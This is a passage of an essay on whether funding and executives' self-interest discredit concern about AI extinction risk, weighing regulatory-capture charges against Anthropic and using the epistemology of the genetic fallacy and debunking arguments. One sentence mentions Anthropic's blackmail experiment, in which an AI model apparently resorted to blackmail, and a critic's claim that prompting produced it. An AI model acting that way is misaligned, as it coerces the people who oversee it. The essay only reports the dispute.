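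Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, and a startup with revenue of $40 million spends half. But the same is true of safety rules that nearly everyone wants. Testing a new drug is a heavier burden for a small firm than for a large one, and few people would let the small firm skip the trial. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, an expensive rule counts as capture only if it serves the companies at the public's expense. Whether Amodei's rules do so depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which can't be determined from compliance costs. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, because people can download them and remove the safeguards.

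A company trying to shut out its rivals should want rules that apply to small firms and resist rules that bind mainly itself. Amodei's record doesn't fit that well. Lawfare reports that he favours exempting smaller companies and points to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose requirements apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The startup in the example above would pay nothing under such a threshold. Startups dispute that the exemption protects them, and they could be right if they build on a large company's model and that company passes on its costs. The waiting period would most constrain whoever has the strongest model. By Karpf's account Anthropic was winning the race in September, so the rule would slow Anthropic down, though making everyone wait could also preserve its lead.

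The other companies fit the theory no better. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. If they thought safety rules would give them control of the market, they would have had reason to support it.

The companies' positions on state laws are more suspicious. Curi reports that an AI safety bill Anthropic put forward in October would have let federal law override state laws on AI, an idea the company had broadly opposed. One of its senior policy officials later walked back parts of the bill, and Anthropic says it opposes overriding the states unless there are rigorous federal rules. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, says OpenAI also wants to block states from regulating. But lifting state rules would save startups money as well as these companies, so this looks more like ordinary lobbying for lighter regulation than a scheme to drive out competitors.

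Such lobbying is common. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* summarises *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), which searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence. The paper identified 27 established patterns of capture and likened the industry's methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. But a company can capture a regulator without mentioning extinction, and the easiest way may be to say that there is nothing to worry about.

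In an August 2026 post, Amodei answered that treating all regulation as capture is "an overly simplified picture", since many people think of regulation as something that restrains companies. He is right about regulation in general, but that doesn't show that his own proposals would restrain Anthropic. They could entrench it even if he doesn't intend them to. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, told TheWrap that people who fear AI might be unintentionally helping big technology firms. His claim is about the effects of regulation and doesn't assume that any executive is dishonest, so it gives no reason to doubt that the fear is sincere.

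### Amodei before Anthropic

Alexander's main reply is that Amodei was worried about AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, when he didn't work in technology. Alexander cites a 62-page record, dated October 27, 2013, of a strategy discussion between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worried about AI. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped companies could cooperate rather than race. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept bringing the conversation back to raising money and winning.

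The 2013 record is weaker evidence than what came later, because a person can debate an argument without believing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he came to understand the risks after joining the field in 2014 and was working on them by 2016. Both dates are long before he had a company to promote, so Anthropic's profits can't have first made him worry.

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, extends the point beyond one man in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* (2026), a post on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. In 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded, she stayed with people near San Francisco who already worried about AI risk, and she counted about twenty of them locally. That is enough to refute the claim that AI executives invented the idea. But one of her readers replied that whether executives now use it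 to promote their companies is a separate question, and that he couldn't immediately rule it out.

An early belief doesn't explain when somebody chooses to talk about it. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. His September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. In November 2026 he was warning again that AI might pass beyond human control. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, or he may have said what suited OpenAI at the time, and the 2015 post is consistent with both explanations.

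Someone can also sincerely believe for years, with no money at stake, that AI is likely to kill everyone, and be wrong. Self-interest may affect an executive's view of what to do about the danger more than his view that the danger exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers and that building it too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic has sought a middle way. That conclusion may be right, but it also lets him keep his company. A listener has more reason to be wary of it than of his statement that the technology is dangerous, which is awkward for its maker to say.

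Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks someone with so much to gain shouldn't set the rules. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he remarks that Amodei is very concerned, but not enough to delay selling shares. He also objects to Amodei's comparison between bank regulators and METR, an outside group that would monitor Anthropic, because bank regulators have government penalties behind them.

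In September, Sacks put a similar challenge to the companies, asking why they needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). They don't need it, and VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Six weeks is a short delay if the danger is extinction. Amodei's defence is that only a law can make every company comply. Both a sincere and an insincere person could reasonably refuse to fall behind alone, so the refusal is poor evidence either way.

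### Whether donors and companies can both be to blame

The companies and the philanthropists are accused of different things. The donors in Weiss-Blatt's account allegedly paid other people to spread the fear, while the executives allegedly spread it themselves because it brings in money. A list of grants to think tanks is therefore no evidence about Amodei's motives, and Anthropic's plans to sell shares don't explain why a think tank was writing about extinction years earlier.

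Both explanations could still be true. Donors might have kept the idea alive until the companies found a use for it, and the two groups overlap if, as Bass says, some of the donors own a large stake in Anthropic. But if donors' money is enough to explain why senators keep hearing about extinction, then the fact that they keep hearing about it is only weak evidence that the companies are promoting fear for profit.

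Sacks said in 2025 that donors' propaganda had turned Americans against AI, and in 2026 that Anthropic was using fear to get ahead. For both to be true, the fear has to hurt the industry while helping Anthropic. Suppose a company has 30 percent of a $100 billion market, and public fear shrinks the market to $75 billion. It would then need more than 40 percent of the market to increase its sales. Rules that drove out enough rivals might give it that share. The claim that fear works as advertising is harder to reconcile with these charges, because the same fear would have to make people want more AI.

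## The view that a belief's origin has no bearing on whether it is true

Critics say that donors paid for the think tanks and the fellowships, and that executives talk about extinction because it helps them sell shares. A defender of AI risk concern could grant all of that and still say that the money makes no difference to whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, illustrates the general point with the example of a cat on a mat. If the cat is there, the belief that it's there is true, whether the believer is a priest or a convict, and whether he saw the cat or got the idea from a blow to the head.

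By the same reasoning, nobody can show that a belief is true by praising its origin. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study says her constituents won't elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had cost her campaign contributions instead, we might admire her courage, but her courage wouldn't make the position right. This also applies to people who defend concern about AI risk. When Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to warn about extinction, his sacrifice was a reason to think he was sincere, but it didn't support the truth of his warning.

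### How the fallacy got its name

The "genetic" in "genetic fallacy" refers to genesis, not genes. In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler reviewed Will Durant's book *The Story of Philosophy* and complained that Durant committed "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" throughout. Adler meant that Durant explained philosophers' psychology when he should have examined their logic.

Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, often credited with the term "genetic fallacy", meant something narrower by it. In their 1934 logic textbook, they warned against substituting the history of a science, an art or an institution for an analysis of its logical structure. A historian can describe every step by which geometry developed without showing which theorems follow from which axioms. Klement says that later writers widened the term to cover judging any belief by its cause. Those writers never quite agreed on whether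 this includes approving of a belief as well as rejecting it. One textbook defined the fallacy as condemning a claim because of its source, but its explanation of the mistake would also rule out approving of a claim for that reason.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach supplied the theory behind the label in 1938. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, explains that Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification". Discovery is how a physicist comes upon a theorem, which psychologists and historians can study. When she presents the theorem to others, with the reasoning rebuilt to show how the facts support it, she is in the context of justification. Ward also cites a suggestion that Reichenbach wanted to rule out any distinction between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science, which would explain why he cared so much about keeping the scientist's identity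 out of justification.

The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. Fallacy Files notes that the dream is not evidence for or against the ring. Chemists had to test the idea, and after that it no longer mattered that it came from a dream.

### Lewis's bank balance and Dworkin's luck

C. S. Lewis gave the best-known defence of this view in a 1941 essay. Suppose he does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank, and you suspect wishful thinking. Lewis says you can only find out whether he is right by doing the sum yourself. If his arithmetic is right, his wishes are irrelevant. They may explain a mistake, but you have to find the mistake first.

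C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are. He named it after an imaginary thinker, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anybody, since he could assume that his opponents were wrong and explain what had led them to their error.

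Much of the argument over AI is Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's term for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are. When David Sacks said that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, he hadn't yet shown that they were wrong to oppose it. Lewis thought that both sides would use this tactic against each other until nobody trusted reason at all.

His advice is hard to fault for anyone who can do the sum. But a bank balance is a convenient example, because a competent adult can check one in ten minutes. Nobody can check the chance of extinction from AI that way. People estimate it through a series of judgments, about how capable the systems will become or how well companies will control them, and wishful thinking can bias each judgment slightly without producing an error as obvious as a mistake in addition.

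The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a similar view in 1996 with a more extreme example. A well-off man believes that justice requires higher taxes on people like him, and he is rather proud of believing it. Scientists then prove that all moral opinions, including his, come from hidden self-interest. Dworkin says the man still has no reason to change his mind, because his opinion was about justice and he never offered his own unselfishness as an argument for the tax. He can "count it as a piece of luck" that self-interest led him to the right answer. Dworkin compares him to theologians who held that only people chosen by God see the truth, and who continued to believe that they were among the chosen.

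A researcher who would never have come across the arguments for AI risk without a donor's grant could say that the grant has no bearing on whether her belief is true, as could a doctor whose paid trip led her to trial data. But the researcher has to be able to tell that the arguments are good, and the money may have affected that judgment. Vavova objects that, on Dworkin's view, people could ignore even the news that someone had hypnotised them into a belief.

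Dworkin's argument is also hard to apply to AI, because he was defending moral opinions. He thought astrology and orthodox religion must pass causal tests of reliability, because they are meant to explain what causes what. Whether AI could cause human extinction is a causal question too. The luck reply might still protect the moral part of AI risk concern, such as the opinion that a small chance of extinction deserves serious attention, but not the claim that the chance exists.

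### When a cause is evidence

The origin of a belief can't make it true or false, but it may still be evidence about whether the belief is true. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, asks what could make a belief trustworthy apart from the process that produced it. No human can work through all the lines of play behind a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue, but people trust the move because they know how the program selects moves.

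Klement finds nothing wrong with several arguments that infer a belief is probably true from how it was formed. If somebody with good eyesight believes that the cat is on the mat because she's looking at it in daylight from six feet away, her belief is very probably true. He finds it much harder to argue from a belief's origin that it is probably false, because an unreliable process can still produce a true belief. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. The argument requires a process that is wrong more often than right. Klement's example is a teenager who makes a point of believing the opposite of whatever his parents believe. He thinks such processes are rare.

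Most of the time, though, people don't know exactly what caused a belief and have to work it out. Klement is most interested in a form of argument for such cases. Writing before the 2004 Olympics, he imagines being sure that Athens will host them without remembering where he learned it. He knows he doesn't form beliefs like that by guessing, so the best explanation is that he read it in a newspaper or got it from another reliable source. He concludes that it's probably true. Philosophers call reasoning to the best explanation "abduction", and Klement calls this version self-referential because it goes from a belief's existence to that same belief's truth.

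The argument can also start from other people's beliefs. Whole communities have believed for centuries that the Gospels tell the story of a real man, and someone might say that the best explanation is that he existed. A sceptic could answer that wishful thinking, or pressure to conform, explains the belief better. Klement doesn't say who is right, but he insists that the sceptic's reply is fair. The believer's argument depends on a claim about what caused the belief, so the sceptic can dispute that claim without committing the genetic fallacy, even though the reply sounds just like it. If the sceptic is right, the argument fails, though the belief may still be true.

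People use the same form of argument about AI when they say that so many experts wouldn't be worried about nothing. They think the best explanation is that the experts have noticed a real danger. A critic who replies that donors hired people because those people were already worried commits no fallacy, because he is offering a rival explanation for the number of worried experts.

He still has to show that his explanation is better, and whether it is depends on whose worry he's explaining. Large grants from the past decade are a decent explanation for hundreds of organisations that use similar language. They can't explain the twenty or so people near San Francisco whom Katja Grace knew to be worried in 2009. Both explanations can be partly right, in which case the number of experts is weaker evidence than it looked, but still some evidence.

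A belief can lose its support even if nobody reasoned badly. Klement describes a man in a business suit walking into a convenience store. You'd reasonably expect him to buy something, until you notice that he's wearing a ski mask and holding a pistol. In the same way, it's reasonable to take the agreement of experts seriously until you learn who funded them.

### Tobacco, paranoia and the CIA

Cigarette companies once used the genetic fallacy on a large scale. Boudry (2021), in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, recalls that German scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer, that Nazi Germany introduced the first public smoking ban, and that Hitler gave his own money to an institute that researched the dangers of tobacco. When Western governments considered smoking bans much later, the industry publicized this history.

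Smoking causes cancer, even though it would be hard to think of a worse donor. Boudry says the history is irrelevant only because the independent evidence is overwhelming. Without such evidence, he thinks, a belief's origin can count heavily against it. If a friend tells you that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he has persecutory delusions, you will stop taking the idea seriously. Boudry thinks you'd be right to, even though it might still be true.

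Ward considers almost the same patient and seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In his example, a paranoid schizophrenic claims that someone is watching everything he does, and a critic concludes that the claim must be false because the illness produced it. Ward says this doesn't follow, because people who care about the man and know he's ill may well be watching him. The critic could make the argument valid by adding the premise that every belief this illness produces is false, but that premise isn't true.

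The two cases differ in how likely each claim was to begin with. The CIA taps very few people's phones, and your friend's word was your only reason to think it had tapped his. The diagnosis removes that reason, so the claim is again as unlikely as it was before he told you. In Ward's case, however, the illness itself gives people a reason to watch.

Learning who paid the experts only returns a person to the opinion he held before he heard from them. If he already thought extinction was a ridiculous idea, he may feel that the funding shows it to be false, but he still needs a reason for his original opinion, as anyone else would.

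Boudry also claims that there is no principled distinction between the reasons for a belief and its causes. His example is the Ouija board, where a cup spells out messages although nobody feels themselves pushing it. Psychologists explain this by tiny muscle movements that people make without noticing. That explanation strongly undermines belief in ghosts because the moving cup was the evidence for them, and muscle movements account for it better. Pointing out that people who use Ouija boards are often grieving would explain their belief without addressing the evidence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's complaint about Anthropic's blackmail experiment is like the muscle-movement explanation, since she says the researchers' own prompting produced the result. Her lists of grants are more like the point about grief.

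Ward thinks that explaining where a belief came from is useful even when it doesn't refute the belief. He defends a "modest" version of this approach, which aims only to show that people's premises need another look and that they are less justified than they suppose. For example, if a drug company paid for medical research, that is a reason to look harder at the methods. Ward adds that critics have to do this case by case and can't use it to dismiss an entire tradition of research. That counts against rejecting the whole field of AI safety because one foundation has paid for so much of it.

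Yudkowsky thinks people should question their own beliefs more than this. He says they change their minds less often than they think, and tend to keep old ideas even after learning that they came from a bad source. So someone who learned most of what she believes about AI from a teacher she no longer trusts should reconsider all of it, and be very suspicious if everything he taught her still seems right. She shouldn't simply adopt the opposite views, since a bad source can be right by accident. He also says that technical arguments, where they exist, take priority over guesses about people's motives. This is a good rule, even though it suits Yudkowsky, whose institute depended on donors.

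### Four things to conclude from a billionaire

It is a fallacy to argue that AI risk is unreal because a billionaire funds the people who warn about it. Hitler donated money to research on the harms of tobacco, and smoking is still harmful. The argument would work only if the claims billionaires pay for were usually false, and the critics haven't shown that.

"A billionaire funds them, so their argument is invalid" is a fallacy too. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. In Ward's example, a boy named Jason reasons that every animal in the ocean is a fish, that dolphins live in the ocean, and that they are therefore fish. His argument is valid, but its first premise, which he got from teachers who knew nothing about dolphins, is false. The same test applies to the argument that companies will build AI they can't control, that such AI could kill everyone,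 and that companies will therefore build AI that could kill everyone. This argument is valid no matter who pays for it. People who call an argument "invalid" often only mean that it is bad, in which case they should say which premise they doubt.

It is reasonable to say, "A billionaire funds them, so check their data." This doesn't assume that the data are wrong, and if they turn out to be fine, the funding no longer matters. Much of the case for AI risk consists of arguments rather than data, so often a premise will need checking instead. But it must be possible to finish checking. The cigarette executives who met in 1953 also called for more evidence, and they planned to keep calling for it indefinitely.

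"A billionaire funds them, so their headcount shows little" is also reasonable, provided someone was using the headcount as evidence and the funding affects who gets counted. If a donor hires 200 people on condition that they think AI is dangerous, anyone who surveys his staff will find that all 200 think so, whether or not it is. If he hired them without asking what they thought, the survey might be stronger evidence.

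## The view that some origins undermine a belief

A survey of that donor's staff would be poor evidence for an outsider, but each of the 200 employees also has to decide whether to trust her own opinion. Vavova starts from a similar problem that the philosopher G. A. Cohen faced. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is supposed to be true because of what its words mean, while a synthetic one, such as "some bachelors own cats", is true because of how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. So in some sense Cohen accepted the distinction because he went to Oxford, and that was "no reason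 to think that the distinction is sound". This disturbed him, but he found it hard to believe that he was being irrational, since most people's views on politics and religion have a similar history. He eventually suggested setting such "morose meanderings" aside.

Suppose Joan finishes a doctorate in computer science with two good offers. One is a two-year grant in London from a foundation that pays for AI safety research. The other is a fellowship in Toronto, in a department where hardly anyone takes talk of extinction seriously. She picks London because her sister lives there. Two years later, she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century. Friends who went to Toronto have read the same papers and put the chance at 1 percent. Joan's grant is up for renewal in the spring, and she suspects it won't be renewed if she stops worrying about AI. Should any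 of this make her doubt her estimate?

### Never justified, or justified until she found out

In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), Roger White distinguished two ways a cause can count against a belief. A blocking debunker is a cause that kept the belief from ever being justified. With an undermining debunker, the belief was justified until the believer learned about the cause.

Suppose Joan never read the arguments properly. She wanted the grant, everyone else who had one believed in the risk, and she drifted into believing in it too. This is a case of blocking, which makes her belief unjustified even if she never notices what happened. Suppose instead that she read everything carefully and responded sensibly, so that her belief was justified in December. Then in January a colleague tells her that the foundation has stopped funding every researcher who became less worried. This news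 may undermine her belief.

Information of this sort can give someone a reason for doubt even if it is false. Schechter, in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, gives the example of someone who wants to dance like a chicken and then gets strong evidence that a party entertainer hypnotised him into wanting it. He should distrust the desire, even if nobody hypnotised him. Joan's colleague may also be wrong about the foundation, but Joan has a reason to be less confident until she finds that out. If she then learns from the records that several people changed their minds and still got their money, her belief is as well justified as it was in December. If she had never read the arguments, learning this would not justify her belief, because she would still lack reasons for it.

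People who say that safety researchers "only believe it because of the money" usually seem to mean blocking. Blocking is hard to show from outside, because the critic has to know how a particular researcher came to her view and what she had read. Undermining is easier, since a critic only has to tell Joan something true and worrying about her funding. But this only gives her a reason to reconsider her belief, and doesn't show that she was unreasonable to hold it before he spoke.

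### Rules that condemn too much

A general rule for separating bad causes of belief from harmless ones would help. A critic might tell Joan that she would believe in the risk even if AI were perfectly safe. This criticism relies on a principle that White called Truth Sensitivity, which says that a person is justified in believing something only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false. The principle works well for thermometers, since one stuck at 20 degrees is no guide to the temperature, even when it is 20 degrees.

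The rule works badly for juries. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* (Egeland, 2022) quotes White's example of jurors who have fingerprints, eyewitnesses and a DNA match. They think the defendant is guilty, so they also think that nobody framed him by planting all the evidence. But if somebody had framed him that way, the jurors would have the same evidence and would still think that nobody had. The rule therefore implies that they aren't justified in thinking he wasn't framed. Since he can't be both guilty and framed, it also implies that they aren't justified in thinking he is guilty.

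White also had a more general objection, which applies to any belief. Joan believes some ordinary claim *p*, such as that London is in England. D is the claim "*p*, or I do not believe *p*".

1. D follows trivially from *p*, so Joan, who believes *p*, can infer D and believe that as well.
2. For D to be false, *p* would have to be false while Joan believed it.
3. In that situation she would still infer D from *p*. So she would believe D even if it were false, and by Truth Sensitivity she isn't justified in believing it.
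4. But anyone who is justified in believing *p* is also justified in believing what trivially follows from it.
5. So Joan isn't justified in believing *p*.

The same argument works for any belief, so the rule implies that nobody is justified in believing anything. A defender can avoid this by rejecting step 4, as Robert Nozick did when he proposed a similar rule for knowledge. But most people would rather give up the rule than accept the result, which is that Joan can reasonably believe that London is in England but can't reasonably believe that either London is in England or she doesn't believe it is.

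Another candidate, Explanatory Relevance, requires that a belief be explained at least partly by the fact believed. For example, the cat on the mat helps explain why a person looking at the mat thinks there is a cat there. If Joan's grant fully explains her worry, and no actual danger helps explain it, the rule counts against her. The philosopher Richard Joyce uses a similar rule against moral beliefs. He says that no belief should keep its standing once we have a complete explanation of it that doesn't assume it is true.

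Egeland repeats two objections from Shaun Nichols. The first is that Antoine Lavoisier was justified in believing the caloric theory of heat because he had good evidence for it, even though the theory is false and its truth therefore can't have explained his belief. The second is that someone can reasonably expect to be at work at eight tomorrow because of his plans, even if a train strike later makes that belief false. His arrival can't explain the belief because it hasn't happened yet.

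The objection about the future matters a great deal here because Joan's belief is a forecast. Whatever happens in 2060 can't have caused her belief in 2026, or her Toronto friends' expectation that humanity will survive. If Joan's belief is suspect because the event it predicts didn't cause it, then so is every prediction that AI will turn out fine, and so is tomorrow's weather forecast.

Defenders of the rule have tried to repair it. *Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2023) examines several versions, including one that lets a belief pass if some fact helps to explain both the belief and the thing believed. For example, falling air pressure causes both the storm and the forecaster's expectation of it. Similarly, facts about how companies train AI systems, and how hard they compete, might explain both Joan's worry and a later disaster. To use the repaired rule against her, a critic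 has to show that those facts had no part in making her worry, which is much harder than showing that the grant had some part. Even so, the repair doesn't quite work. If the storm turns out to sea, there is no storm for the air pressure to explain, but the forecaster still had good reason to expect one.

Critics may also appeal to luck, since Joan could easily have gone to Toronto and come to think otherwise. Egeland gives a good counterexample. A young girl asks her mother where babies come from. The mother had planned to say that storks bring them and is surprised to hear herself telling the truth. The girl came close to having a false belief, but her belief is reasonable and probably counts as knowledge. Likewise, somebody raised by flat-earthers would have grown up thinking the earth was flat, but that gives nobody else a reason to doubt that it's round. So if something is wrong with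 Joan's belief, it can't be merely that she nearly went to Toronto.

### Why the participant can't count on her luck

Vavova looks for evidence of a mistake, not for a kind of cause that always undermines a belief. In Primed, her pet-therapy experiment, a participant learns that subliminal cues may well have biased her. She might answer as Dworkin would: "Pet therapy does work, and I believe that it does, so how lucky that I wasn't primed!"

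This is a bad answer from her, but the experimenter could correctly say the same thing about herself, since she has no evidence that anybody primed her. Vavova makes the same point with another pair of cases. If a friend remarks that you might be a brain in a vat, you can dismiss the possibility. But if he then confesses that he tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, you should worry, even though your experience would be the same either way.

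From this she draws what she calls the Good Independent Reason Principle: to the extent that people have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about a claim, they must revise their confidence in it accordingly, as far as they can. Being "mistaken" includes being overconfident, unreliable or inconsistent, as well as having a false belief.

The reason has to be independent of the claim and of the arguments and evidence for it. Otherwise the participant could use her reading of the data to show that she had read the data well.

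Vavova gives no formula for how far to revise a belief. The right amount depends on how good the reason for revising is, how badly the influence distorts people's judgment, and how likely it is to have affected this person. A 70 percent chance of having been primed should worry a participant more than a 30 percent chance. The direction of the revision can also be unclear, because it depends on which way the influence pushed. Joan may have exaggerated the danger to please her funder, or played it down to avoid sounding mad to her friends in Toronto.

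Vavova tests the principle on several versions of Cohen's story. In one, each university hires one of two chefs, and one of the chefs puts antidepressants in the food, whose side effects include false beliefs that no facts can change. Cohen doesn't know which chef his college got, so he is in much the same position as the participant and should be less confident. In another version, W. V. Quine at Harvard is charismatic and A. J. Ayer at Oxford is boring. Students who copy their teachers are then more likely to be at Harvard, so Cohen can worry a little less. He may use this reasoning even if he only knows about the effect of charismatic teachers from a psychology class at Oxford, since the reasoning doesn't depend on his views about analytic truths.

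In reality, Cohen had always thought that the two universities were equally good at training philosophers. If there is a right answer about the distinction, one group had it wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard's. Vavova concludes that he had to become less confident. He couldn't argue that Harvard must be worse on the grounds that it would have led him to reject a sound distinction.

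A stricter principle would require people to revise their beliefs unless they had independent reason to think they were *not* mistaken. Vavova rejects it because it leads back to general scepticism. Nobody has independent evidence that they aren't a brain in a vat, since any evidence might be part of the illusion. Critics of funded research sometimes rely on the stricter principle without noticing, when they demand proof that the money has had no effect. On Vavova's account, Joan doesn't have to provide that proof, and her critics have to produce some evidence that the money is likely to have misled her.

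### What Joan may say in her defence

The Toronto comparison is some evidence of that. Before she looked into AI risk, Joan thought the two places equally good for learning about AI, and she chose between them for unrelated reasons. People with her training went to each and read the same papers, but one group's figure is now twenty times the other's, so the two figures can't both be about right. The renewal makes her position worse than Cohen's, because it gives her a motive that he never had. But if she has no evidence about what the foundation does, or about how often grants of this kind change people's minds, her suspicion about the renewal adds little.

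She can't defend herself by saying that the arguments are strong, that she remembers being struck by their strength, or that she sincerely believes what she says. All of this would be just as true of her if the money had affected her judgment. She also can't dismiss her friends in Toronto by arguing that anyone who says 1 percent must have missed something.

If the foundation has renewed the grants of several people who concluded that the risk was small, she may cite that as evidence that her motive for staying worried is weaker than she thought. She may also cite her record on predictions that could be checked, such as whether the next model would pass a certain dangerous test. It counts in her favour if she overestimated the danger about as often as she underestimated it, and against her if she predicted a string of disasters that never happened. She may also point out that the researchers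 in London work with the most advanced models every day, while those in Toronto mostly read about them. But she needs a reason to think that this kind of experience improves people's judgment, other than that it leads them to agree with her. She could also ask an unpaid colleague to look for weaknesses in her reasoning.

She does not have to forget the arguments for AI risk, only put them aside while she considers how reliable she is likely to be. She then goes back to them with whatever confidence she has left.

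Joan might also argue that the evidence about AI is so thin that 20 percent and 1 percent are both reasonable, so it hardly matters which one the grant led her to. This defence relies on permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Vavova thinks permissivism offers less protection than it seems to, because a person can fail by her own standards. Suppose Joan believes a reassuring experimental result only after other teams have repeated it, but accepts a frightening one the first time. She can check her own notes for this pattern, which no reasonable standard allows and which is what one would expect if the money had affected her.

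### How much weight her judgment keeps

Vavova's principle doesn't specify how much confidence Joan should lose. Bourget and Mendelovici have a test that can be put into numbers. In their simplest example, Carlos learns that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. He then learns that Alice gives everybody an A. Bob was just as likely to get an A if he was a bad student, so the grade no longer supports Carlos's conclusion. In general, someone's justification J for a belief P loses its force when she learns that J is no more likely if P is true than if P is false. J supports P only if p(J | P) > p(J | not-P), where the bar means "given that".

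Suppose Joan starts out thinking that the main arguments for AI risk are as likely as not to be sound, and after two years of study she finds them convincing. Suppose also that, without the money, she would have ended up convinced 70 percent of the time if the arguments were sound and 20 percent of the time if they weren't. Finding herself convinced should then raise her confidence that they are sound from 50 percent to about 78 percent, because 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.10) is roughly 0.78. If the hope of renewal raises her chance of being convinced to 90 percent when the arguments are sound and 60 percent when they aren't, her confidence should rise only to 60 percent. If she would have ended up convinced 90 percent of the time either way, her confidence should stay at 50 percent, because her being convinced after two years of study is no evidence about whether the arguments are sound.

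These figures are invented, and in real life nobody could give Joan the right ones. But they show why "the money had some effect on you" is a weak charge. The money could have had a large effect on her and still left her judgment with some value as evidence. Nor is it enough for her to show that she would sometimes have rejected a bad argument. The value of her judgment depends on how much more often she would reject bad arguments than good ones.

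Bourget and Mendelovici think that their test covers every case of undercutting evidence and that beliefs with suspicious causes need no special rule. A cause is relevant only if knowing about it helps someone judge how closely her evidence is connected to the truth. They also use the test to show how a chain of reasoning can fail when each link looks sound. In their example, Vera gets an A+ in Fred's class, so she is probably a good student, so Excellent University will probably accept her for graduate study. But Fred helps with admissions there and tends to block his best students. The grade still shows that Vera is good, and being good still helps people get in, but an A+ from Fred is no longer a reason to expect that she will get in. If Joan gets her renewal, she might reason similarly that the foundation funds good work, that good work comes from people with good judgment, and that her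 estimate is therefore probably about right. If the foundation also prefers alarmed researchers to calm ones of the same quality, her renewal is a poor reason to think that her 20 percent isn't too high.

In their most surprising example, a random cosmic event gives a child called Gabby the belief that ripe Gala apples are red, and fixes it so firmly that no experience could strengthen or weaken it. She grows up, sees plenty of ripe Gala apples, and then learns about the event. Bourget and Mendelovici say that her belief is still in good standing, despite its absurd cause, because she has seen the apples.

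Egeland seems to reach a different verdict. He thinks that a debunking argument can succeed in several ways. The reason on which someone bases a belief may be no good, as Freud thought when he traced belief in God to wishful thinking. Or the reason may be good, but something else she has learned defeats it, or she doesn't properly base her belief on it. Gabby's belief doesn't depend on what she has seen, so by Egeland's standard she holds it unjustifiably, however good her evidence is. Both sides have a point, because one is judging Gabby's grounds for thinking that the apples are red, which are excellent, and the other is judging whether she bases her belief on them, which she doesn't.

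Even if Joan's belief depended entirely on the grant, she might still have good grounds for it in the papers on her desk. But Gabby can trust her eyes because the cosmic event didn't affect them, whereas Joan has to judge whether the papers are any good, and the money that sustains her belief may also have affected that judgment. Joan can safely use Gabby's defence only where it requires little judgment from her, as with a proof that a computer has checked.

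### Which causes spoil an explanation

Schechter offers a more intuitive way to tell harmful causes from harmless ones. He thinks information about a belief's causes counts against it only by ruling out, or making less likely, the explanations of how the believer could have got things right. He once looked in his fridge because he was a bit peckish, and saw that the bulb had burned out. His hunger helped to cause his belief about the bulb and had nothing to do with whether it was true, but nobody would think that it made the belief doubtful. Suppose instead that someone has learned a lot about Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, from an eminent astrobiologist, and then hears that the astrobiologist loves to play pranks on non-scientists. He had a good explanation of how he came to be right about Europa, since an expert knew the facts and passed them on, but the news makes that explanation doubtful.

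A grant can be like the hunger or like the prankster. If it only gave Joan the chance to look at the evidence, as the paid conference trip did for the doctor, we can still explain how she could have got things right. If the foundation also discouraged her from reporting good news, that explanation is in doubt, since she may have stopped looking for any. Most grants probably help people look at the evidence and also discourage some findings a little.

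Schechter applies the same account to emotions. He suggests that a fear is fitting only if there is a danger, and perhaps only if it is in proportion to the danger. If someone learns that researchers gave him a fear of lizards by implanting a false memory, he has a reason to be less afraid. If Joan picked up her dread from frightened colleagues, she may need to correct it more than her estimate.

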